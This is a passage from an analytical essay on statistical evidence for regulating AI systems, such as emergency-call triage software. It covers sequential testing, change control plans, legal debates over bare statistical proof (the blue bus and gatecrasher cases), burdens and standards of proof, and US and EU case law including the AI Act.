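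Resetting did better than alpha-investing in both columns, mainly because most of the simulated versions were good. Alpha-investing is more useful against a developer who keeps submitting bad ones, but a developer could exploit it by submitting harmless updates to build up a budget and then using it to test a risky one. After 20 approvals in a row, the developer could take a test at an alpha of about 50%. A regulator could prevent this by capping alpha at 5% for any single test, which leaves the guarantee intact.

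Developers could also split one product into many to get a new budget for each. deVadoss proposes giving each company a single budget to divide among its products as it likes. The guarantee holds for any division fixed in advance, but the regulator has to know which products belong to which company.

### Change control plans

The law also has to let manufacturers improve a product without applying again every time. Predetermined change control plans are a working example. In a presentation to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, the MHRA described three parts of these plans: the changes a manufacturer intends to make to its device, the methods for making and controlling them, and an assessment of their effects. In the United States, Congress wrote the plans into law in 2022. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the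 changes in the plan without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new application.

A plan for the emergency-call system might allow monthly retraining on recent calls if each new version passes a test of 181 fresh calls with at most four failures. If all twelve versions in a year failed exactly 5% of the time, there would be a 45% chance that at least one passed. Because the plan sets the number of updates in advance, the regulator can divide alpha among them. Splitting 5% equally gives each update 0.42%, which raises the minimum for a test with no failures from 59 calls to 107. Without such a calculation, quality can slip even if the manufacturer follows the plan.

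The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, Healthcare Today reports. The regulator is also opening a third phase of the AI Airlock, a scheme for trying out new ways of regulating with developers. This phase will test how to monitor devices after release.

### Risks of early use

The public bears much of the risk of a trial period. Participants in a drug trial consent, but a caller with chest pain doesn't choose the control room and may never learn that software sorted the call. Supporters can reply that callers already face human errors, and that waiting for perfect evidence leaves those errors in place. A developer can also first run the system silently alongside the dispatchers. This yields the same failure counts without affecting anyone's care, though it doesn't show how dispatchers will behave once they see the system's answers.

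How human supervisors behave matters because supervision is the main reason for accepting weaker evidence. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a human in the loop can become superficial governance, with a person still responsible for a decision the system has already made. If the system wrongly labels a call "low priority", a dispatcher may agree too readily, leaving the error uncorrected and uncounted. Regulators could require dispatchers to classify a random sample of calls before they see the system's answer.

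Uncounted errors also make a system look more reliable than it is. If staff notice only half of all failures, a system that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 2.5% of the time, and it passes the test that allows four failures in 181 calls 53% of the time instead of 4.9%. No sequential method corrects for this. The Commission wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices, but voluntary reports can't provide a failure rate. Independent reviewers need to check a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

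Even good evidence of failure may not get a system withdrawn, because by then hospitals have reorganised their work around it and the manufacturer can go to court. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, has complained to the MHRA about low-visibility enforcement and says firms that neglect clinical evaluation put responsible competitors at a disadvantage. Members of the Commission suggested faster ways to settle disputes. deVadoss proposes that each approval expire after a declared number of tasks, with the developer having to pass a new test to continue. The regulator then wouldn't have to win a dispute to end an approval. Similarly, American airworthiness certificates remain valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

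Withdrawing a system can also do harm. In deVadoss's simulation, switching to a fallback after the failure rate rose to 20% cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if using the fallback for one task does more than 0.19 times as much harm as a failure, the switch does more harm than good. A regulator that counts only the system's failures will always favour withdrawal, even if callers are left on hold because the control room has let most of its dispatchers go. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring control rooms to keep enough trained staff until full authorisation.

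The case for provisional approval is much weaker when harms can't be undone. Like any single error rate, the e-value treats all failures alike. If a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 calls, a trial of 113 calls has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Provisional approval suits systems whose failures are frequent enough to measure, quick to show up and possible to correct. Regulators need strong evidence before the first release of a system that can kill without warning, or one whose published weights anyone can copy.

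## The case that probability alone does not amount to proof

Under every approach described so far, a regulator approves a system once the statistical evidence is strong enough. Many lawyers and philosophers doubt that statistical evidence is ever sufficient by itself. Their examples come from the courtroom, where a judge can accept that a claim is probably true and still refuse to act on it.

### The blue bus

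At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving through Winthrop, Massachusetts, when an oncoming bus forced her to swerve into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus starting a half-hour trip along the route at 12:45.

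Smith lost without a jury considering her case, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the result in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). A private or chartered bus could also have used the street, and it was not enough that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim. The court required evidence that could produce actual belief. It reasoned that even if most cars made in a given year are coloured, nobody may conclude from that alone that a particular car isn't black.

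The decision is puzzling because civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false. Nobody gave the court a percentage, but later writers have supplied hypothetical ones. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, imagines that the defendant runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The risk of a mistake is 30% in both cases, yet courts will typically find against the company only when there is a witness.

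### The gatecrasher

A higher percentage doesn't remove the discomfort. In Enoch and colleagues' version of a case that goes back to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people are in a stadium, but only 10 of them bought tickets. John was there, and nobody knows anything else about him. He is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, which is more certainty than most eyewitnesses could offer, but most people would not find against him. If the organiser sued everyone in the stadium and the courts accepted this evidence, he would win all 1,000 cases, including the 10 against people who had paid.

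In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills the man. The chance that the pellet came from Tice's gun is 95%, but Thomson expects her readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder, even though he certainly attempted it.

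### What numbers do to trials

Tribe, who taught law at Harvard, was answering a proposal by two other scholars, Finkelstein and Fairley, that jurors should use Bayes' theorem. He thought numbers would mislead juries, and a recent Californian case gave him an example. A prosecutor had multiplied made-up frequencies for six features of a couple, including a blond ponytail and a partly yellow car, and told the jury that there was one chance in 12 million that the defendants were innocent. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Even if the figure were right, among 24 million couples about two would match, so a matching couple would have roughly an even chance of being innocent. (Someone who reads an alpha of 5% as the chance that an approved system is unsafe makes the same mistake.)

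Correct arithmetic can mislead too, because it leaves out whatever is hard to count. In Finkelstein and Fairley's example, a palm print like the defendant's is on the knife that killed his girlfriend, and one person in a thousand has such a print. A juror who had put the chance that he used the knife at 25% should raise it to 99.7% under the theorem. But this assumes that the killer was certain to leave a print and that nobody framed the defendant. Tribe adds a 10% chance that the killer left no matching print, perhaps because he wore gloves, and a 10% chance of a frame-up, which together lower the result to 75%. No witness can testify to either 10% figure, so jurors would probably remember the 99.7%.

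Tribe's other objection would apply even if the probabilities were exactly right. Jurors who convict at a stated probability of 95% tell the defendant that they accept a one in twenty risk of punishing an innocent person. Tribe acknowledges that any court system convicts some innocent people, but he sees a great moral difference between jurors who try to be certain and are sometimes wrong and jurors who aim for a 1% error rate. To him, a trial is partly a ritual that shows respect for the accused by requiring as much certainty as people can reasonably reach.

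Tribe also rejects the cost-ratio rule, which the legal scholars John Kaplan and Alan Cullison had proposed for verdicts. In his illustration, a false conviction is one-third worse than a false acquittal, so jurors following the rule would convict above a probability of 4/7, or 57%. He objects that the harm of a false conviction depends on how it came about, since a lynching is worse than an honest mistake after a fair trial. If anyone is to use such a model, he would rather lawmakers apply it once for all trials than have juries apply it in each case.

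Tribe still thinks a plaintiff should win on bare statistics if they make the claim probable enough, the plaintiff can explain why there is no better evidence, and the defendant has no believable answer.

### A causal link between evidence and fact

According to Thomson, people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it has no causal link to the fact it is meant to prove. In her version of the bus case, a taxi causes an accident in a town where six in ten taxis belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the fact that it was red would explain why it looked red. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why a red taxi caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has neither kind of causal link to the accident.

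Thomson accepts some statistics as evidence about an individual case. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population, for example, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

She finds it much harder to say why a causal link should matter when it doesn't raise the probability. She starts with a lottery in which Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets. His friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and he would be wrong to tell Bert to throw the tickets away. Someone who invites others to rely on a claim that could seriously harm them if it is false needs something that guarantees its truth, and a high probability doesn't. Jurors impose a penalty simply by saying "guilty", so people expect a similar guarantee from them.

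### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues use a different test, which they call sensitivity. A finding is sensitive if the court would most probably not have made it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, a fairly reliable witness would probably have said so, and the court would have decided differently. The Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same whoever caused the accident, so a finding based on it is not sensitive. Another legal scholar, Michael Pardo, prefers a related property called safety, which means roughly that the finding could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*.

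Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. In system A, courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty. System B doesn't meet that standard, but it convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that anyone who chose A would be making a fetish of knowledge.

Enoch and colleagues distrust bare statistics because of how relying on them affects behaviour. Suppose John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, paying hardly changes his chance of punishment, so he may as well climb the fence. If courts rely on video of people climbing the fence, paying protects him. Where such incentives are absent, or other practical reasons outweigh them, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to treat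 statistics as inferior. They also note that relying on statistics never seems suspicious in some decisions about sharing out resources or taking precautions.

### Mistakes that need an explanation

Another philosopher, Martin Smith, argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that sensitivity separates the cases in the wrong way. Suppose a witness truthfully says that the bus was blue, but has a secret grudge against the Blue Bus Company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about the grudge may rely on what she says. A court often can't tell whether evidence is sensitive without first deciding whether the defendant is guilty.

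Smith suggests normic support instead. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or that another company had copied the logo. If 90% of the buses are blue and this one wasn't, no such explanation is needed. Smith would make normic support a necessary condition for any verdict of guilt or liability. A high probability could be a further condition, because some witnesses give normic support but are quite likely to be wrong.

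Smith's standard conflicts with some convictions that courts have allowed. Police sometimes search a DNA database with a sample from a crime scene and find a match with someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but if one occurred it would need no special explanation, so under his standard the match alone would not be enough to convict. Smith leaves open whether to reject the convictions or the standard.

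### The reply from accuracy

People who accept probability as proof compare how many mistakes each rule would produce. Suppose one company owns 80% of the buses and causes 80 of 100 accidents that no one witnessed. If courts always find against that company, they are wrong 20 times, but if they never do, 80 victims get nothing from the company that hit them. Tribe himself says that demanding a higher percentage here would make no sense if the aim were to minimize mistakes.

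They also point out that all evidence is ultimately statistical, as Tribe accepts in a footnote. If a witness is 70% reliable, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies belong to someone else. Accepting her word while rejecting equally reliable market-share evidence looks arbitrary.

People who think statistics alone can be proof can explain the intuition that they can't without sharing it. Psychologists have found that people pay too little attention to background frequencies. A court may also wonder why a plaintiff who offers only a bus company's market share has nothing better, such as a dented bus or a driver's log. If such evidence would normally exist, its absence lowers the probability of her claim. This explains real cases well, but not the gatecrasher example, which rules out any further evidence. There, Enoch and colleagues accept that sensitivity may explain only why people distrust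 statistics, not why the law should. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, similarly holds that reasons about knowledge and belief, apart from accuracy, don't lead neatly to the conclusion that statistics can't establish liability.

The incentive argument is the hardest to dismiss for those who accept probability alone as proof, because they also argue from consequences. If the largest bus company pays for all 100 accidents, its competitors pay for none, and their drivers have less reason to be careful.

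### Approval is about a rate

These arguments mainly concern trials, so applying them to AI approval means extending them. A court may have to decide what one bus did on one night, whereas a regulator has to determine how often a system fails, which is itself a statistical fact. Tribe excludes such questions from his argument at the outset, because courts can't avoid mathematics when they have to determine a market share or someone's expected lifetime earnings. He also accepts that a professional body with enough time and skill could learn not to be swayed by impressive numbers, though he doesn't expect this of juries.

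A properly run approval test also has the features that Thomson and Enoch et al. find missing in the bus case. There is a causal link, because the system's true failure rate helps to explain how many test cases it gets wrong. The result is sensitive to whether the system is acceptable, and alpha measures how sensitive. With an alpha of 5%, the regulator would most probably have refused the system if it had been unacceptable. The test also gives developers the right incentive, because lowering the failure rate raises the system's chance of passing.

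The objection does apply to a regulator who relies too much on prior probabilities. Suppose 98% of applicants are acceptable and the cost-ratio rule allows a 5% chance that a system is unacceptable. The regulator could approve every applicant without testing any of them. That would repeat the blue bus case, because the decision would rest entirely on what other systems are like. The regulator would approve bad systems as readily as good ones, so developers would soon have little reason to build good ones. A regulator who refuses an untested system because most of its competitors are bad treats the developer like one of the ten people who paid at the stadium. Priors can reasonably influence how strict a test is, but they shouldn't replace it. The cap on alpha that Bates and colleagues derive from the cost of a trial would prevent approval without a test.

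Martin Smith's standard is more demanding. It requires that, if the evidence were misleading, there would have to be an explanation. A system that fails 5% of the time can pass a test by luck, with nothing further to explain. More test cases make such luck rarer, but an explanation still isn't required. If his standard applied to approvals, no random sample could meet it alone, however large. But he proposes it only for verdicts of guilt or liability, and approving a system doesn't accuse anyone. He also accepts that statistics alone may justify believing that a claim is very likely. Regulators could therefore certify an upper bound on the failure rate, with its confidence level, instead of declaring the system safe.

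Tribe's worry about openly accepting a risk remains. If control rooms handle a million calls a year, a threshold of 5% allows nearly 50,000 mistakes. He would rather not announce such a figure in a criminal trial. But he adds that if courts did punish people despite a measured doubt, candor about it might have great value and could create pressure for reform. Regulators are in that position because they accept some failures whenever they approve anything, and publishing the number lets people object to it.

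### When an approved system harms someone

Suppose a man with chest pain calls for help, the software marks his call as low priority, and he dies before the ambulance arrives. If his family sues, the court has to decide about that one call. A certificate that the system misclassifies fewer than 5% of calls doesn't show that it handled this one correctly, any more than a bus company's market share shows that its bus caused a particular accident. The family has the same problem if it can prove only that the system often fails.

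Both sides need the recording of the call, the system's output and a note of what the dispatcher saw. Nobody can reliably reconstruct these afterwards, so a regulator has good reason to require the provider to keep them as a condition of approval. If the provider has kept nothing, a court could follow Tribe's suggestion for cases where a party can explain its lack of better evidence, and treat the family's statistics as enough to require the provider to produce some believable evidence of its own.

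### When the system does the judging

The objection is strongest against systems that themselves accuse people. Suppose two programs detect cheating in exams, and 5% of the students each one accuses are innocent. The first looks for passages that match other students' answers. The second accuses everyone at exam centres where cheating is very common. A regulator who looks only at the share of accusations that are false would approve both. But the second program puts an honest student in the same position as John outside the stadium. Nothing she does in the exam can protect her from it, and a student who knows this has little reason not to cheat.

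A regulator could test for this by inserting copied passages into honest scripts and counting how often the program flags them, then changing only the exam centre and counting how often its answer changes. The first program should flag the copying and give the same answer when the centre changes, while the second would do the opposite. Paul and Nandy's software checks for bias in a similar way, by varying a customer's apparent age or income, but this test also varies the conduct that ought to matter.

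Ignoring group information can make a system less accurate. If 8% of the first program's accusations were false and only 5% of the second's, the choice between systems A and B would seem to favour the second program. But Enoch and colleagues suggest that other considerations may outweigh accuracy in some cases of profiling. An exam authority has a strong practical reason to accept the first program's somewhat higher error rate, because the second would encourage the cheating it is supposed to prevent.

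Emergency calls are different because using a caller's age to send an ambulance sooner doesn't involve accusing anyone or give anyone a reason to behave badly. Age changes the odds of a heart attack, and Enoch and colleagues say this kind of decision about resources arouses no suspicion. A regulator therefore has much more reason to restrict group information in software for policing or exam monitoring than in software that sorts emergency calls.

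### Rights and error rates

Some people believe that nobody may trade away certain rights for fewer mistakes, such as the right to hear the reasons for a decision and to answer them. Tribe similarly argues that a trial's fairness depends on more than the number of correct verdicts. Suppose software gets 1% of benefit claims wrong and allows no appeal, while caseworkers who listen to each claimant get 3% wrong. Someone who puts the right to a hearing first could prefer the caseworkers, and a stricter alpha for the software would not change that person's mind. A regulator who agrees should make a hearing a separate condition of approval, however well the software scores on tests.

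Such a right has to be a right to particular treatment that a public body can give everyone. It can't be a right never to suffer a mistake, because then caseworkers couldn't decide claims either. Some would have the right include an equal limit on errors for each group, although testing for that takes many more cases.

Defenders of these rights also have to say how many more wrong decisions they would accept to protect them. Choosing the caseworkers over the software means 3,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,000. Requiring the software's operator to offer an appeal to a person would avoid much of this conflict, because it would give claimants a hearing and correct some of the 1,000 mistakes. But it would help only claimants who know they can appeal and are well enough to do it.

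## Who must prove what before a regulator or a court

Test data often don't settle whether a system is good enough. When they don't, the party with the burden of proof loses. The standard of proof sets how strong that party's evidence must be to win. In most civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Neither the burden nor the standard includes a significance level, though lawyers and judges have often tried to read one into them.

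### When the data are thin

The emergency-call system that made 2 errors in 59 calls has a failure rate with an upper bound of 10.3% and a lower bound of 0.6%, each at an alpha of 5%. Because 5% lies between these bounds, a developer who had to prove that the rate is below 5% would fail, and so would an authority that had to prove it is above 5%.

| Calls tested | Developer can prove the rate is below 5% | Neither side can prove its case | Authority can prove the rate is above 5% |
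|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 failures | 7 or more |
| 181 | 0 to 4 failures | 5 to 14 failures | 15 or more |

The burden of proof alone decides the outcome for any result in the middle column. With 181 calls, a system with an acceptable true failure rate of 3% lands in that column 63% of the time.

When data are thin, the party that controls them can often supply more. The evidence scholar David Kaye (1987) argues in *Apples and Oranges* that if a party fails, without good reason, to produce evidence it could have obtained cheaply, that failure should count against it. This would apply to a developer that submits only 59 of its thousands of recorded calls, but not to an authority that has no recordings of its own.

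### Why "more likely than not" is not a 50% significance level

A legal standard of proof concerns how probable a claim is given all the evidence. Barnes (2001) calls this the "belief probability". Alpha is a different kind of probability, so you can't calculate one from the other alone.

Kaye was replying to the law professor Neil Cohen, who had proposed that a party should win only if the whole confidence interval around the probability of its claim lies above the legal threshold. Cohen gave the example of a coin that comes up heads 51 times in 100 tosses. The 95% interval for its chance of heads runs from about 41% to 61%, and Cohen took this to mean that the true value lies there with 95% probability. But the coin's chance of heads is fixed, while the interval changes from one set of 100 tosses to the next, and about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. How much anyone should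 believe in a particular interval also depends on what they knew about the coin beforehand.

To show that this matters for verdicts, Kaye adapts Cohen's example of a dispute over a computer chip. The chip came from one of two machines. Half the chips from the poor machine work, compared with 60% from the better one, and the poor machine makes twice as many batches. In Kaye's simplified version, the seller wins if the chip came from the better machine. The only evidence is a sample of 100 chips from the same batch. Kaye compares three rules, using approximate error rates.

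| Rule | Working chips the seller needs | Seller wrongly wins | Seller wrongly loses | All verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha of 5% | 58 | 5% | 34% | 15% |
| Equal error rates | 55 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| More likely than not | 57 | 8% | 27% | 14% |

Cohen preferred equal error rates because civil law treats both sides alike. Kaye replies that Cohen confused how bad a mistake is with how likely it is. If a wrong verdict for the seller is as bad as one for the buyer, the court should make as few mistakes as possible, and the more-likely-than-not rule does that. The pass mark under this rule depends on how many batches each machine makes, which doesn't affect the pass marks under the other two rules.

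The same holds for the emergency-call test if, as in the earlier base-rate calculation, acceptable systems fail 1% of the time and unacceptable ones 5%. Suppose a regulator approves any system that is more likely acceptable than not. In 181 calls, the regulator would allow five failures if a fifth of applicants are unacceptable, four if half are, and three if four fifths are, which correspond to alphas of 10.7%, 4.9% and 1.8%. A test with an alpha just under 50% would allow eight failures, but if half of applicants are unacceptable, a system with eight failures has a 99.7% chance of being unacceptable.

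*Legal Sufficiency of Statistical Evidence* reaches the opposite conclusion for estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, a common kind of evidence. It argues that the preponderance standard is equivalent to a test with a significance level just below 50%, so an estimate is sufficient whenever it favours the party relying on it. This equivalence holds if nothing known beforehand makes one value more likely than another. A regulator who initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would give the system with eight failures a 56% chance of being acceptable. But that regulator would also have to believe that half of all applicants misclassify most of their calls. The 50% rule is reasonable for, say, an estimate of lost profits about which a court knows nothing else, but less so for product approval, because regulators usually know something about what applicants submit.

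Legal claims also tend to have several parts. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* discusses a plaintiff who has to prove three things, each 60% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 21.6%, so it seems the plaintiff should lose. A developer who has to show that a system is accurate, robust and secure faces the same problem. The article proposes treating the standard as a ratio that compares the two sides' accounts, with no fixed 50% threshold. Four failures in 181 calls are 2.4 times as likely from a system that fails 1% of the time as from one that fails 5%, which favours the developer. With five failures, the ratio is 2.2 to 1 against the developer. Kaye would object that such a ratio only measures how well each account fits the data, and that the account that fits better can still be less likely to be true.

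### Why a 5% level is not 95% certainty

The opposite mistake is to treat a significant result as almost certain proof. According to *Statistical Significance and the Burden of Persuasion* (Kaye, 1983), the party offering statistical evidence "understandably covets" testimony that the data are significant, because the word sounds like a finding that the claim is true. Yet a system with four failures in 181 calls passes at an alpha of 5%, and if enough applicants are unacceptable, it may still be more likely unacceptable than not.

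The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. The psychologist David Raskin reported 77% to 92% confidence in lie-detector tests of criminal suspects. As Kaye explains, Raskin meant the probability that a suspect who fails the test is lying, which depends on how many of the suspects tested are liars. An expert who reports 92% confidence in an AI system could mean that kind of probability or the confidence level of a bound, so a court or regulator has to ask which one the expert means.

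### Kaplow's argument from conduct

Kaye bases the standard of proof on the harm each kind of mistake causes. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, instead examines how the standard changes what people do before any case begins. Weaker proof requirements deter more harmful conduct, but they also discourage useful conduct by people who fear a mistaken finding against them. He argues that the best standard balances these two effects, and that the factors that determine it are almost entirely different from those behind the "more likely than not" standard.

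A more-likely-than-not rule can undermine deterrence. Suppose an authority inspects 1,000 systems a year, of which 200 are unacceptable, with a test that flags 90% of unacceptable systems and 5% of acceptable ones. It flags 180 unacceptable systems and 40 acceptable ones, so a flagged system is probably unacceptable and the authority withdraws it. If the threat of withdrawal reduces the number of unacceptable systems to 2 the next year, the authority flags about 50 acceptable systems and 2 unacceptable ones. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, it would then have to ignore every flag, and careless developers would soon return.

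A regulator who follows Kaplow might therefore keep withdrawing flagged systems even though most of them are good. That is harsh on the 50 careful developers, and some others who see it happen will never enter the market. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how many harmful systems it deters, how many good ones it discourages, and how much harm or benefit those systems would bring. Defenders of the traditional rule object that no court could collect this information. An authority that sees every application in a field could perhaps estimate it roughly, but the better solution here is to test flagged systems a second time, which would clear most of the good ones and still deter developers from submitting bad ones.

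### What American courts have held

*Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, brought standard deviations into American discrimination law. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. The U.S. Supreme Court calculated that random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court added in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt random selection if the gap were more than "two or three standard deviations".

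Two standard deviations correspond to a significance level of about 4.6%, and three to about 0.27%, so the footnote's rule of thumb covers a seventeenfold range. The Court didn't need to choose between them, since the probability of such a gap arising by chance was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. It also relied on how easily the selection process allowed discrimination, since commissioners chose the jurors largely at their own discretion and could recognise Spanish surnames.

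The statistics established only a prima facie case, meaning one that wins unless the other side answers it, so the burden shifted to the state. Texas lost because it offered almost no explanation and never called the commissioners to testify. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the inference of discrimination implausible because three of the five commissioners were themselves Mexican-American.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) concerns an earlier stage, when a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. *Significant Statistics* (2010), a law review article, describes the resulting duty of federal judges as gatekeeping. The Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other factors, a technique's known or potential rate of error. It set no maximum, and a judge can admit a method with a fairly high error rate if the expert discloses it. A developer who offers a failure rate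 measured on a handful of hand-picked cases would struggle with this factor, because the method's error rate can't be determined. The exact upper bound from a random sample has a known error rate, although a judge could still find that the sample doesn't represent the callers in dispute.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a drug company's argument that reports of side effects too few to be statistically significant could not matter to a reasonable investor. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its revenue. Investors sued because the company had predicted strong growth without disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. The Court reasoned that doctors and the FDA act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may want to know about it too. The FDA had warned Matrixx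 in 2009 without citing a statistically significant result, relying instead on 130 reports, the small number of such reports about similar products, and studies showing that zinc can damage the sense of smell.

The decision was narrow because the Court had to decide only whether the investors' complaint could go ahead, and declined to define reliable evidence of causation. It also held that statistical significance remains relevant and that adverse reports alone aren't enough. Colds themselves can cause a loss of smell, so even many reports from users of a cold remedy would have left the cause in doubt. Complaints about an emergency-call system have a similar weakness because they don't show how many calls went well, but they can still be a good reason to investigate.

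Courts haven't consistently followed that flexible approach elsewhere. *Error Costs, Legal Standards of Proof and Statistical Significance* (Kobayashi, Gelbach and Burtis, 2017) contrasts *Matrixx* with other areas of law that use fixed significance levels taken from academic work. Those levels reflect what researchers want before they announce a discovery. A court that uses them also adopts a judgment about how serious mistakes are, which was made without litigants in mind.

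### Benzene and antibiotics

Regulators who want to restrict something already in use face different burdens of proof in the United States and the EU. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, and OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise. OSHA estimated that the new limit would require about $266 million of investment and benefit 35,000 workers.

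Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, concluded that OSHA had put the burden of proof on the wrong party. The agency first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. Only three of the nine justices signed the passage on the burden. A fourth, Justice Powell, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could act. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the new limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally delegated the decision to the agency.

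Stevens separated the size of the risk from the strength of the proof, much as an approval test separates the threshold from alpha. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to draw the line between them and said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA's proof that a risk was significant didn't have to come near scientific certainty. The agency could make cautious assumptions, and risk protecting workers too much, if reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

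OSHA might even have met this burden with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000. This is close to the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. But OSHA had rejected the estimate and made no finding of its own, because it believed it didn't need one.

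Under the EU's precautionary principle, the authority has less to prove. In 1998 the Council of the EU withdrew its authorisation of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to speed their growth, because resistance to it might spread to bacteria that infect people. The manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002, in one of two judgments covered in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The court held that authorities could act before harm occurred and without conclusive evidence that the risk was real. But as the commentary *Precautionary Principle* reports, it also ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The authority must first carry out a risk assessment that considers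 how probable and how serious the harm is.

Suppose an authority has tested 181 calls and found ten failures, a measured rate of 5.5%. A system exactly at the 5% threshold would do at least that badly 42% of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant. Under Stevens's standard, the authority could arguably still act if it had first explained why a failure rate above 5% is a significant risk, because the data slightly favor a rate above 5%. With seven failures, the data would slightly favor a rate below 5%, and the authority would probably lose. Under the precautionary principle, seven failures and a good explanation of how the system misjudges heart attacks might be enough for temporary limits. A general worry that AI is unpredictable would not be enough under either.

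The precautionary principle mainly permits authorities to act on uncertain evidence. It is less useful to members of the public who want to force an authority to be stricter. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines challenges to EU measures that the challengers considered too weak. It finds that the EU Court has taken a "quantitative threshold approach" to regulatory acts. The paper considers this approach legally appropriate but unable to do justice to the principle.

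Drugs and pesticides need approval before sale, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. EU pesticide law, for example, requires the applicant to establish that a product has no harmful effect on human health. If the data are insufficient, the product stays off the market, and the authority doesn't have to prove anything. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes shifted the burden in this way for toxic substances, and took its failure to do so for workplaces as a sign that OSHA bore the burden.

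### Burdens under the AI Act

The AI Act puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must ensure that a high-risk system meets the requirements, declare that it does, and demonstrate this to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. But for most uses in Annex III, nobody outside the company examines the evidence before the sale, so the provider itself judges whether it has met that burden.

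An authority that steps in later has to do more. If it has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds the system doesn't comply, the authority can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can restrict it if the provider doesn't act. The authority can also require measures against a system that complies but endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to give reasons, which the provider can contest in court. The Act doesn't state how probable non-compliance or danger must be.

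An authority's simplest case is against a provider that can't produce its technical documentation. The provider is in breach whether or not the system works, so the authority doesn't need statistics to prove it. The provider's burden therefore has the most effect on record-keeping.

It is harder to say who must prove that a system performs well enough. Suppose the provider with 2 errors in 59 calls chose a rule that the measured failure rate must be below 5%, and declared that the system complies. The data don't establish whether the true rate is above or below 5%. If the provider still has the burden of proof when an official reviews the file, the official can demand a better test or order a withdrawal. If the authority has the burden, the system stays on sale. The duty to demonstrate compliance favours placing the burden on the provider. The provider will answer that it ran the test Article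 9 required, against a threshold set in advance. No court has decided the question, since the testing rules don't apply until December 2027.

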